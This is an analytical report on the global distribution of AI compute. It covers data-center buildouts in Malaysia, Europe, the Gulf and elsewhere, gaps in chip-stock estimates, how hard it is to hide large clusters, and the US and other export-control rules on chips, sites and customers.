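Data centers in Johor have both American and Chinese customers. *Market Spotlight SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), by the market researcher DC Byte, lists Microsoft, ByteDance and the Singaporean internet company Sea Group in a timeline of the area. Satellite images in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* show that ByteDance's site at Sedenak Tech Park was a textile complex in 2020. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a multi-year contract in September 2026 for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites run by Firmus, an Australian developer. Johor also has the largest project on ChinaTalk's list of compute that Chinese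 companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. DayOne, which split off from the Chinese data-center company GDS, probably does not own most of them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* that the company's bank financing for Johor doubled in October to 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $17.9 billion with its chips. Tenants who bring their own hardware would explain the difference, although DayOne may have other funding.

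Singapore is the main reason for Johor's data center boom. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has since released capacity in small amounts, including 200 MW in August 2026. Land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as in Singapore, and electricity costs about half as much. Only 0.7% of Johor's capacity was vacant in mid-2026, even though builders had added 212 MW in the previous six months.

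Planned data centre capacity in Southeast Asia is about four times what now operates, and Malaysia has the largest share of a 6 GW pipeline, according to Stan's *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (2026). Some of these plans are at a very early stage. DayOne and TNB's generating arm have signed an agreement to "explore" up to 1.5 GW of on-site power for a new campus in Selangor, near Kuala Lumpur, according to Xinhua's *Malaysian, Singaporean firms explore 1.5 GW power solution for Selangor data center* (2026).

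Large electrical transformers take 29 to 48 months to arrive, longer than it takes to build the data centers. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes growing opposition to the industry's use of resources. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's water regulator had already warned of widespread shortages within five years, a warning that did not count new demand from data centers. If Nvidia's November halt on shipments to the region lasts, finished buildings could stand empty.

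### Europe

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025, according to the scenario project Europe 2031. Five percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026 is about 1 million H100e. The project built a database of European AI data centers of at least 10 MW and expects them to reach a total of about 2 GW by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries.

Few of these sites are large by American standards. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, found that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less computing power combined than Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which had 818,000 H100e in November. Europe's total could still be a million H100e or more, because the comparison leaves out small and unreported sites.

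Norway has the best-documented sites. OpenAI may be using CoreWeave's site in the south, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*. The British AI cloud company Nscale has 30 MW running at Glomfjord, near the Arctic Circle, according to Nscale's *AI Infrastructure*. It is also building a much larger site farther north, at Narvik. Cheap hydropower is part of the appeal. Electricity at the Narvik site will cost 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*.

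Epoch AI's projection of 265,000 H100e at Narvik by the end of 2026 looks optimistic. At the density of CoreWeave's site, 92 MW would hold only about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI must be expecting newer chips, presumably Nvidia's Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July. The tenant seems to have changed. In 2025, OpenAI announced its first European data center, apparently the same project, with about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs (Crouse, 2025, *Stargate Norway*), but Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the likely user. Nscale plans 230 MW at Narvik and another 290 MW later.

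In neighboring Finland, the neocloud Nebius is due to operate a new 310 MW campus, according to the trade site Datacenter Forum.

The European Union plans to build up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, but the program has moved slowly. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest, and Stargate Abilene in Texas received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, while the Commission was still preparing a formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun on any of the gigafactories by June 2026.

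### The Gulf

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi would cover ten square miles. But Stargate UAE, OpenAI's 1 GW part of the campus, had no chips running in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected that the first two buildings would open at the start of December with chips equivalent to 253,000 H100s, probably owned by the Emirati company G42.

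The newest satellite image behind that projection, from November 2025, shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, but that project is more than a year late. Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, though eight more 100 MW buildings would have to go up by then.

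Export limits on chips could also hold it back. Under the reported terms, G42 or Oracle can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, which is enough B300s for the first 200 MW. Supplying the other 1.77 million H100e would require a larger allowance or chips several times as powerful.

In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and its military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war affects the value of a new 100 MW data center in the UAE. In their model, it was worth 3.5% more than an American one before the war. In the short-war scenario, construction takes six months longer, everything except computing hardware costs 10% more, and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. The Emirati data center is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. If the delay, the cost increase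 and the insurance rate all double, it is worth 7.8% less.

The assumed insurance cost may be too low. According to the same report, $100 million of coverage cost $5 million after the war began, nineteen times the earlier price. At that rate, insuring the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE's first two buildings would cost $380 million a year, five times as much as in the long-war scenario. Owners might insure only part of the value, and the price may have fallen since.

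In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the worldwide buildout. The war has also made the region harder to study. Data Center Map, the directory that published *Stargate UAE*, now hides addresses and coordinates in some countries from the public.

Saudi Arabia has announced three projects, of 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW, but these plans don't show how much capacity the country runs today. Together with the Abu Dhabi campus, the projects would total 8.5 GW and use about 74 terawatt-hours a year at full power. That is about 9% of what the six Gulf states generated in 2023, which was just over 800 terawatt-hours.

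### Japan, Korea, India and the rest

A very rough guess is that Japan had 430,000 H100 equivalents in mid-2026, which assumes it still had the 1.4% share recorded in the old clusters dataset. Pilz and colleagues described Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, all traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI. Connecting a new data center around Tokyo to the grid can take more than five years.

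Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI site operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia in June 2026. Australia has probably gained its first since then. Epoch AI's records, republished by Globaia, show a Firmus building in Melbourne with 18,400 B300-class GPUs. It had enough cooling for them in May but was not quite finished, so the August opening date is an estimate. In December another developer, Skylab, enlarged its proposed South Australian campus by half to 1.2 GW, according to w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW*. That is about 29 times the power of the Melbourne site.

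According to Europe 2031, the largest announced projects total 5 GW in India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada and 2.5 GW in Brazil. Adding the Gulf's projects brings the total to almost 24 GW. If all of these sites were filled with hardware as efficient as Nusajaya's, they would hold about 29 million H100e, five times what all countries outside the United States and China combined had in mid-2026.

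Most other countries have almost no compute. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 77% of the world's colocation capacity, meaning space in shared data centers. A few poorer countries have ambitious projects. Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs in a $4 billion project. If they are as powerful as B200s, they will provide 125,000 H100e, more than the operating sites in Melbourne and southern Norway combined. OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina, and Kenya has attracted a billion-dollar investment.

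### Why speed matters more than cheap power

AI data centers use so much electricity that they might be expected to go where it is cheapest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested this by modeling the finances of a 100 MW data center in each of ten countries. They estimated construction and equipment costs, running costs, taxes, opening dates and revenue over 12 years, added a resale value at the end, and discounted later income. In the model, the US data center was worth roughly $10 billion. They then changed one assumption at a time.

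| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot instead of cool climate | $60 million |

In the model behind the first two rows, a full 100 MW data center with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $75 million a year, so doubling the price would cost less than two weeks of revenue each year. A year's delay costs $543 million rather than the full year's revenue of $2.4 billion, because the owner still earns the revenue later and can usually postpone buying the chips too.

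The order of those two rows depends on high rental prices. The model uses a price of $10 an hour for each GB200, and a 5% change in revenue changes the data center's value by about 8.5%. If the cost of delay shrinks in proportion to that value, revenue would have to fall only 11% for a year's delay to cost as much as a doubled electricity price. A fall in the price of compute would therefore help places like Norway.

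Among the ten countries, the UAE is fastest at 22 months from approval to first operation, not counting any delay from war. The United States takes 24 months, the United Kingdom 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The ranking by value closely follows the ranking by speed. Germany comes last, and an extra year's delay would drop the United States from second to fifth. The times are rough medians, based partly on announced dates, and they assume a favorable location in each country, such as Texas in the United States.

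Malaysia is not in the model, but its experience supports the result. According to Huxiu, Chinese-backed builders in Johor finish a data center in 8 to 12 months by assembling much of it in factories, while American and European builders take 24 to 36. The fast track at TNB, the national utility, approves grid connections within 12 months. Johor also has cheap land and power, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

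### What buyers will pay for trust

According to Lokshin's model, published by the World Bank, Kyrgyzstan could produce compute more cheaply than any of the other 84 countries he studied, but it has only 5 MW of data-center capacity. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most data-center investment among developing economies, though all three rank in the middle on cost.

Lokshin starts with hardware, which makes up about 90% of the cost of a unit of compute and has nearly the same price everywhere. Cheap electricity and a cool climate can affect only the remainder, so production costs differ by 12–20% across countries. He then adds two costs of selling abroad. The first is network delay, which he treats as reducing the value of compute on its way to the buyer, as shipping can for goods. The second is a "sovereignty premium" for buyers who distrust the host country's government, courts or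 data rules.

A premium of just 18% would cancel the whole advantage of a country that can produce compute 15% more cheaply than its competitor. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the export potential of low-cost developing countries.

Expensive financing adds to the problem. If a local operator's cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than an American hyperscaler's, each GPU-hour costs about 29 cents more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest countries.

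The weak point in Lokshin's argument is the premium. Unlike electricity prices, the extra amount a German bank would pay to avoid a data center in Kyrgyzstan isn't published. The premium also depends on the buyer. Chinese companies, for example, rent in Malaysia partly because American law lets them use chips there that they cannot import. Lokshin's arithmetic is more reliable, because a premium of about a fifth would outweigh the cost differences he found.

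### A forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China about 15%, Europe slightly over 5% and all other countries about 11%. These shares are measured in gigawatts. Measured in H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, China's share would be only about 7%.

The researchers assume that the world total grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW in 2031. Annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because the lithography machines that print advanced chips are in limited supply. For Europe, they added up existing and announced data centers and got almost 21 GW, 37% of it in France. China's share comes from forthcoming work by the group behind AI 2027, and the US share is the remainder.

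For the other countries, 11% would be about 41 GW. The largest announcements come to 24 GW, so developers would have to build all of them plus another 17 GW. But these countries may already have about 11%. Trade records leave 13% of compute for them after subtracting Europe's 5%, and their share would be a little lower if measured in gigawatts. The forecast therefore requires their capacity to grow about as fast as the world's, which would be hard if the United States restricted chip sales to Southeast Asia for years or the war in the Gulf resumed.

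The American share looks more doubtful. Just under 70% of 370 GW is about 255 GW, a fifth of the US grid's current generating capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the country added only about 50 GW of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Growth has sped up since, and developers can install their own gas turbines, but legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centers.

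If the United States could power only 200 GW, the chips for the other 55 GW would probably go abroad, since Europe 2031 forecasts that chip supply will limit the world's total compute. If none of those chips went to China, the combined share of Europe and the other countries would rise from about 16% to 31%.

Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which a more ambitious Europe raises its share of compute to 15% by 2031, taking about nine percentage points from the United States and 1.5 from China. Most of the extra data centers would open in 2030 or 2031, and only if European governments had committed to them in 2026.

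## How much compute do the counts miss?

The world totals so far are based on sales of data-center accelerators since 2022. People who ask how much compute these totals miss often mean one of three kinds. Unlocated compute is in the sales total, but no public database has an address for it. Uncounted compute, such as gaming graphics cards, is outside the sales total. Concealed compute is compute that a state or company deliberately hides. These categories can overlap. If a front company buys Nvidia chips for a secret cluster, the cluster is both concealed and unlocated, but the sales total includes its chips because Nvidia recorded the sale.

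### Chips without an address

By early December 2026, Epoch AI had located about 46% of the world's running AI compute. If installation takes three months, about 36 million H100e were running by then, nearly 20 million of them at sites missing from the database. Based on Epoch AI's range for its coverage, the missing amount is between 8 and 25 million H100e.

Since November 2025, the unlocated share has fallen from 85%, but the unlocated amount has grown from about 13 million H100e because companies installed chips faster than researchers found the buildings that house them.

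Most of this compute has a known owner, because sales-based estimates of ownership don't require finding the buildings. Google, the local utility and the tax office know about a Google data center even if Epoch AI has not catalogued it.

### Other designers and older chips

Epoch AI allows 10% for the chip designers it does not track, but its evidence suggests that they add much less. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications. Epoch AI doubts that it did, since Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory that year. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Groq, a start-up, expected $500 million in revenue, enough to buy 20,000 H100s.

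Even if Intel had met its target and Meta had half a million chips, each a fifth as fast as an H100, the three companies together would add less than 400,000 H100e, or 2% of the stock at the end of 2025. Microsoft and the start-up Cerebras also make AI chips but publish little about how many. Smaller Chinese designers add roughly 200,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count.

Chips sold before 2022 would add little to the total. Even if the world had bought as much compute in both 2020 and 2021 as it did in 2022, the total would rise by only 0.6 million H100e, or 1.5%. Many of those chips are also near the end of their useful lives. IFP found that earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years.

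### Gaming GPUs

The largest uncounted stock is in people's homes. Manufacturers shipped about 47 million graphics cards for PCs in the year through the second quarter of 2026, based on quarterly figures from Jon Peddie Research. They shipped 12 million in the third quarter of 2025 (*Global add-in board market $8.8 billion in Q3'25*, 2025), 11.5 million in the fourth (*Q4'25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased 4.4% from last quarter*), and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first (*Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*).

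The firm recently forecast that 172 million cards will be in use in 2028 and 193 million in 2030. Shipments are fairly flat, so about 170 million is a reasonable guess for today.

If the average card performs 5% to 10% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, the cards in use add up to 8.5 to 17 million H100e. The lower end is more likely, because many of these cards are several years old. The 5% to 10% assumption fits the prices, since the average card cost about $730 in the third quarter of 2025, or $7,300 to $14,600 per H100e. That compares with about $17,000 per H100e for a B300, which has far more memory and much faster links.

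Epoch AI treats gaming chips as a minor omission, partly because nearly 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers. Revenue understates gaming chips' share of compute, since gaming cards provide more arithmetic per dollar and gamers were buying them in large numbers long before the AI boom. But that share is shrinking. In the second quarter of 2026, new gaming cards added about 0.6 to 1.3 million H100e, while companies bought about 6 million H100e of AI chips.

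Most of this computing power is useless for training a large model. When many chips train one model, each works through different text and calculates how the model's internal values should change. The chips must then combine their results before the next step. If the model has a trillion values, at one byte each, every update is a terabyte of data. A home connection that uploads 10 megabytes per second would need about 28 hours to send each update, while the links in an AI cluster take seconds. A training run has many thousands of these steps.

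In decentralized training, engineers can compress the updates that machines exchange and send them less often. Even so, the largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used AI accelerators at separate sites. The article also cites an estimate from Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese agreement on AI, that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. It argues that nobody could assemble that many devices in secret, though better training methods would lower the number.

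Running a finished model is much easier than training one. If the model fits in one card's memory, thousands of unconnected cards can each serve different users. Large models have to be split across cards. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte values takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill 63 cards with 16 gigabytes each. Machines that share a model this way pass only a small intermediate result to each other for every word, so a home connection can carry the traffic. But at 20 milliseconds per transfer, the 63 machines would take more than a second to produce each word.

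### Can anyone hide a large data center?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, argues that detecting a site depends mainly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual from above. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

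The 10 MW threshold comes from a single test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A classifier can pass such a test and still raise too many false alarms to be useful across a country. The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, partly because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without clear outward signs. Amazon's fanless standard buildings are another exception, and they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. 15,000 Trainium2s are equivalent to 10,000 H100s.

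The amount of compute that fits under 10 MW also grows with each chip generation. At the density Epoch AI projects for Narvik, Norway, 10 MW would support about 29,000 H100e.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, few enough to check one by one. Above 0.1 MW there were 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of ordinary businesses with similar power use. A larger AI site could pass as a cryptocurrency mine, which also draws steady power day and night. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW. Investigators also need the utility's help to get the records, and a state hiding a data center would refuse it.

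Other methods could help find hidden compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests using thermal images to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, and geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site. Whistleblowers could expose a project even if it was split among small clusters.

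Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if its owner is actively hiding it, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Chip accounting gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Epoch AI could not assign 4.5 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster.

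This limit is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the named owners hide nothing. A government could assemble a secret cluster from chips that a cooperative company bought openly. The accounting is also too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster. Until April 2026, Epoch AI did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its ownership data, which inflated the category by about 1 million H100e. That error was as large as the proposed limit and ten times the size of a 100,000 H100e site.

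Chip smuggling to China is the best-documented form of concealment. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, about as much as seven secret sites of 100,000 H100e each would hold.

### Chips that are counted but can't be used

The sales total also includes chips that are not yet in use. At the end of September 2026, 8 million H100e were not yet installed if installation takes three months, or 14 million if it takes six. Each extra month of installation time lowers the total in use by 2 to 3 million H100e. These chips may be in transit, at a server factory, in a warehouse or in a finished building that does not yet have power.

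It is hard to say how many chips are in each place. One of the few available figures is the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Even company disclosures can be ambiguous. Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean they were operating or had only arrived. Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million were operating at Amazon's two largest Trainium campuses at the end of 2025. The other 400,000 could have been running elsewhere or still in boxes.

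Broken chips matter less because the stock is young. The average H100e in the total was sold about a year before September 2026. Each percentage point in the annual failure rate would therefore remove about 0.4 million H100e if nobody replaced the failed chips, so a 5% rate would remove about 2 million. Manufacturers replace some failed chips under warranty, but buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to get replacements from Nvidia, so China's smuggled stock probably shrinks faster than the same chips would elsewhere.

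Retirement is a small correction too. If every chip lasted only three years, the low end of Epoch AI's range, owners would have scrapped about 1 million H100e by September 2026. With a four-year life, the figure would be under 0.3 million.

### Which gaps matter most?

| Gap | Size (H100e) | Effect on the world total | Effect on national shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocated | 8–25 million | None | Large, if the shares come from lists of sites |
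| Gaming GPUs | 8.5–17 million | Would raise it by 22–44% | Would probably lower the US share |
| Sold but not running | 8–14 million | Lowers the usable total | One or two points |
| Other designers | Under 4 million, probably far less | Raises it slightly | Small, mainly for China |
| Broken or retired | Perhaps 1–3 million | Lowers the usable total | Small |
| Concealed | Perhaps up to 1 million | Almost none | Large for China |
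| Sold before 2022 | Under 0.6 million | Raises it slightly | Negligible |

Unlocated chips do not affect the 72% US share, which is based on trade records. Leaving out chips that are not yet installed would lower that share by one or two percentage points, because the newest purchases went disproportionately to the United States.

Counting gaming cards would change the US share more. If they amount to 8.5 million H100e and a quarter of them are in the United States, the US share of all this hardware would be about 64%. But 72% is the better figure for training large models, since gaming cards contribute almost nothing to that work.

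Concealment is one of the smaller entries in the table, but it matters a great deal for China. One percentage point of the world's stock is now about 390,000 H100e, so a hidden site of 100,000 would move a country's share by only a quarter of a point. If China had a million H100e that the trade-based estimate places elsewhere, its share would rise from 10% to between 12% and 13%. The world total would stay the same, because the sales figures already include those chips. Only a secret factory for advanced AI chips would add to the total, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today.

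## Which laws reach AI compute, and what do they attach to?

More than one government can have authority over the same cluster, because international law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own citizens and companies do anywhere. If Microsoft runs a data center in Johor, the Malaysian government can regulate the site, and the US government can give orders to the company. Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook" because a government can use it to reach machines abroad.

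The United States also claims authority over products. Its export rules apply even when a chip moves from one foreign country to another, and its foreign direct product rule extends them to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An Nvidia B300 shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center can therefore need a US license without ever entering the United States. Foreign governments accept this basis for jurisdiction less readily than the other two, but their companies usually comply because Washington can cut off their supply of chips.

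Several governments may therefore have a claim to the same machines. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government's ability to act on its claim depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it, but that is a much narrower power than being able to switch off a cluster in another country.

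A compute rule puts duties on people who sell, own, run or rent out chips, while a model rule puts duties on developers of AI models and uses training compute only as a threshold for who must comply. The table gives one rule in force for each thing a law can attach to.

| Attaches to | Example | Who must act | What the authority can see or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | US export licenses | Exporter | Sees the declared buyer and use; can stop delivery |
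| Site | EU energy reporting | Data-center owner or operator | Sees power and location, but not chips or tenants |
| Operator | EU cybersecurity rules | Cloud and data-center companies | Sees who they are; can order security fixes |
| Customer | US remote-access rule | Exporters and data centers abroad | Can refuse a license for large Chinese tenants |
| Model | EU AI Act | Developer | Sees training compute; can restrict the model |

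### Rules on chips

The US controls began with a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced chips and computers that contain them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recounted when it amended the controls a year later. The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

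An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,840. The main licensing threshold is 4,800, or 0.3 H100e. Nvidia's A100 is just above it at 0.32 H100e. The H20 is well below the threshold, but the US government began requiring a license for it too in April 2025.

Exporters need a license to send chips above the threshold to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to Macau. They also need one if the buyer is headquartered in any of these places, wherever its data center is. A further list of destinations that require one includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and several dozen other countries, but not India or most US allies.

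The exporter tells BIS who will receive the chips and how they will be used. BIS can refuse the sale or approve it with conditions. Since January 2026, it has considered sales to China case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, or 1.3 H100e. This range includes the H200 but not the B200. The chips must be independently tested in the United States, and sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

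The United States has approved larger sales to Gulf buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 87,500 H100e per company, a third of what the first two Stargate UAE buildings are due to hold. Through these requirements, the US government can learn more about a data center in Abu Dhabi than about one in Texas, where a buyer needs no export license.

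The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to nearly the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries could buy practically none. Most countries in between, including Malaysia, India and the UAE, each got a national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100e, through 2027. DayOne's campus in Johor, Malaysia, alone now has nearly twelve times that amount.

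The cap was looser for American hyperscalers. They could apply for a status that would have let them put up to 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country without it counting toward that country's cap. For Google, with 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, that would have been up to 350,000 H100e per country.

None of this took effect in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

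The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the repeal in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which means it took effect immediately, on November 19, while BIS still collects comments. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the license list because BIS considers diversion from them unusually likely. Nvidia halted server shipments to all of these countries except Brazil, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026).

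Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt in the five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A rack of B300s for Microsoft in Johor therefore needs no license under this part of the rule, but the same rack for a Malaysian cloud company needs one. The distinction makes sense if BIS trusts American companies to know who rents their chips. It also favors American cloud providers over local ones.

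The same rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturing. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a design is for a restricted AI chip unless they can show that it isn't. BIS now accepts fewer ways of showing this when the designer is from certain countries, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad.

Host countries can also control what crosses their borders. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports or transships high-performance American AI chips. This gives Malaysian officials a legal basis for stopping smugglers, but a chip that stays in Johor needs no permit, even if a Chinese customer is using it. The EU added some advanced computing chips to its own export-control list in late 2025.

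China controls foreign chips mostly as they enter the country. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data-center projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing has also reportedly held up the import of the H200s stored in Hong Kong. If those reports are right, it can restrict private buyers too.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, ChinaTalk reported. The cluster-technology controls could let Beijing block a Chinese company from helping to build a cluster in, say, Malaysia, but would give it no authority over Nvidia chips that the company rents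 there.

### Where a chip goes after delivery

An export license records where a chip was supposed to go, but officials have to rely on inspections, informants or location data from the chip itself to find out whether it is still there a year later.

Nvidia has announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. The requirement is a condition of sale, not a law. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date. The article also cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, a check can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not Johor from Singapore.

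The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software or hardware that verifies location, or periodic audits at the buyer's site. This describes the version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

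Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would let a smuggler arrange the right number of chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, although the department could still require surprise visits. Audits do have one advantage over location software, because an inspector counting the machines can notice disconnected chips.

By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach this bill and two others, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, would give allied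 governments 150 days to align their export controls with the American ones.

### Rules on customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent a B200 even if it could not legally import one. The chip stayed where it was, and the company received the results. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

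The new rule leaves most of that position in place and regulates the hardware instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply "significant" compute to companies from China, another embargoed country or Macau. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions.

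According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies in every country, not only the five with new license requirements. It also applies if the data center takes on Chinese customers later, because US export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer even if the chip stays where it is. The usual exception for foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts does not apply.

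"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total at one data center or across linked ones:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100e

About 300 B200s reach the threshold. Tencent's contract in Japan covers 15,000, about 50 times as many. Chinese companies would need about 1,320 separate data centers to rent the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate without crossing the threshold at any of them. Splitting a large cluster on paper would not avoid the threshold, because the rule counts data centers that share resources and workloads as one.

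A customer below the threshold could still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 hours for the main training of its V3 model, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. An H800 has nearly the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 760 of either chip would need about 3,670 hours, or five months, to do the same training. V3 came out in December 2024, and the strongest models have needed far more compute, so the threshold hinders leading Chinese labs more than small ones.

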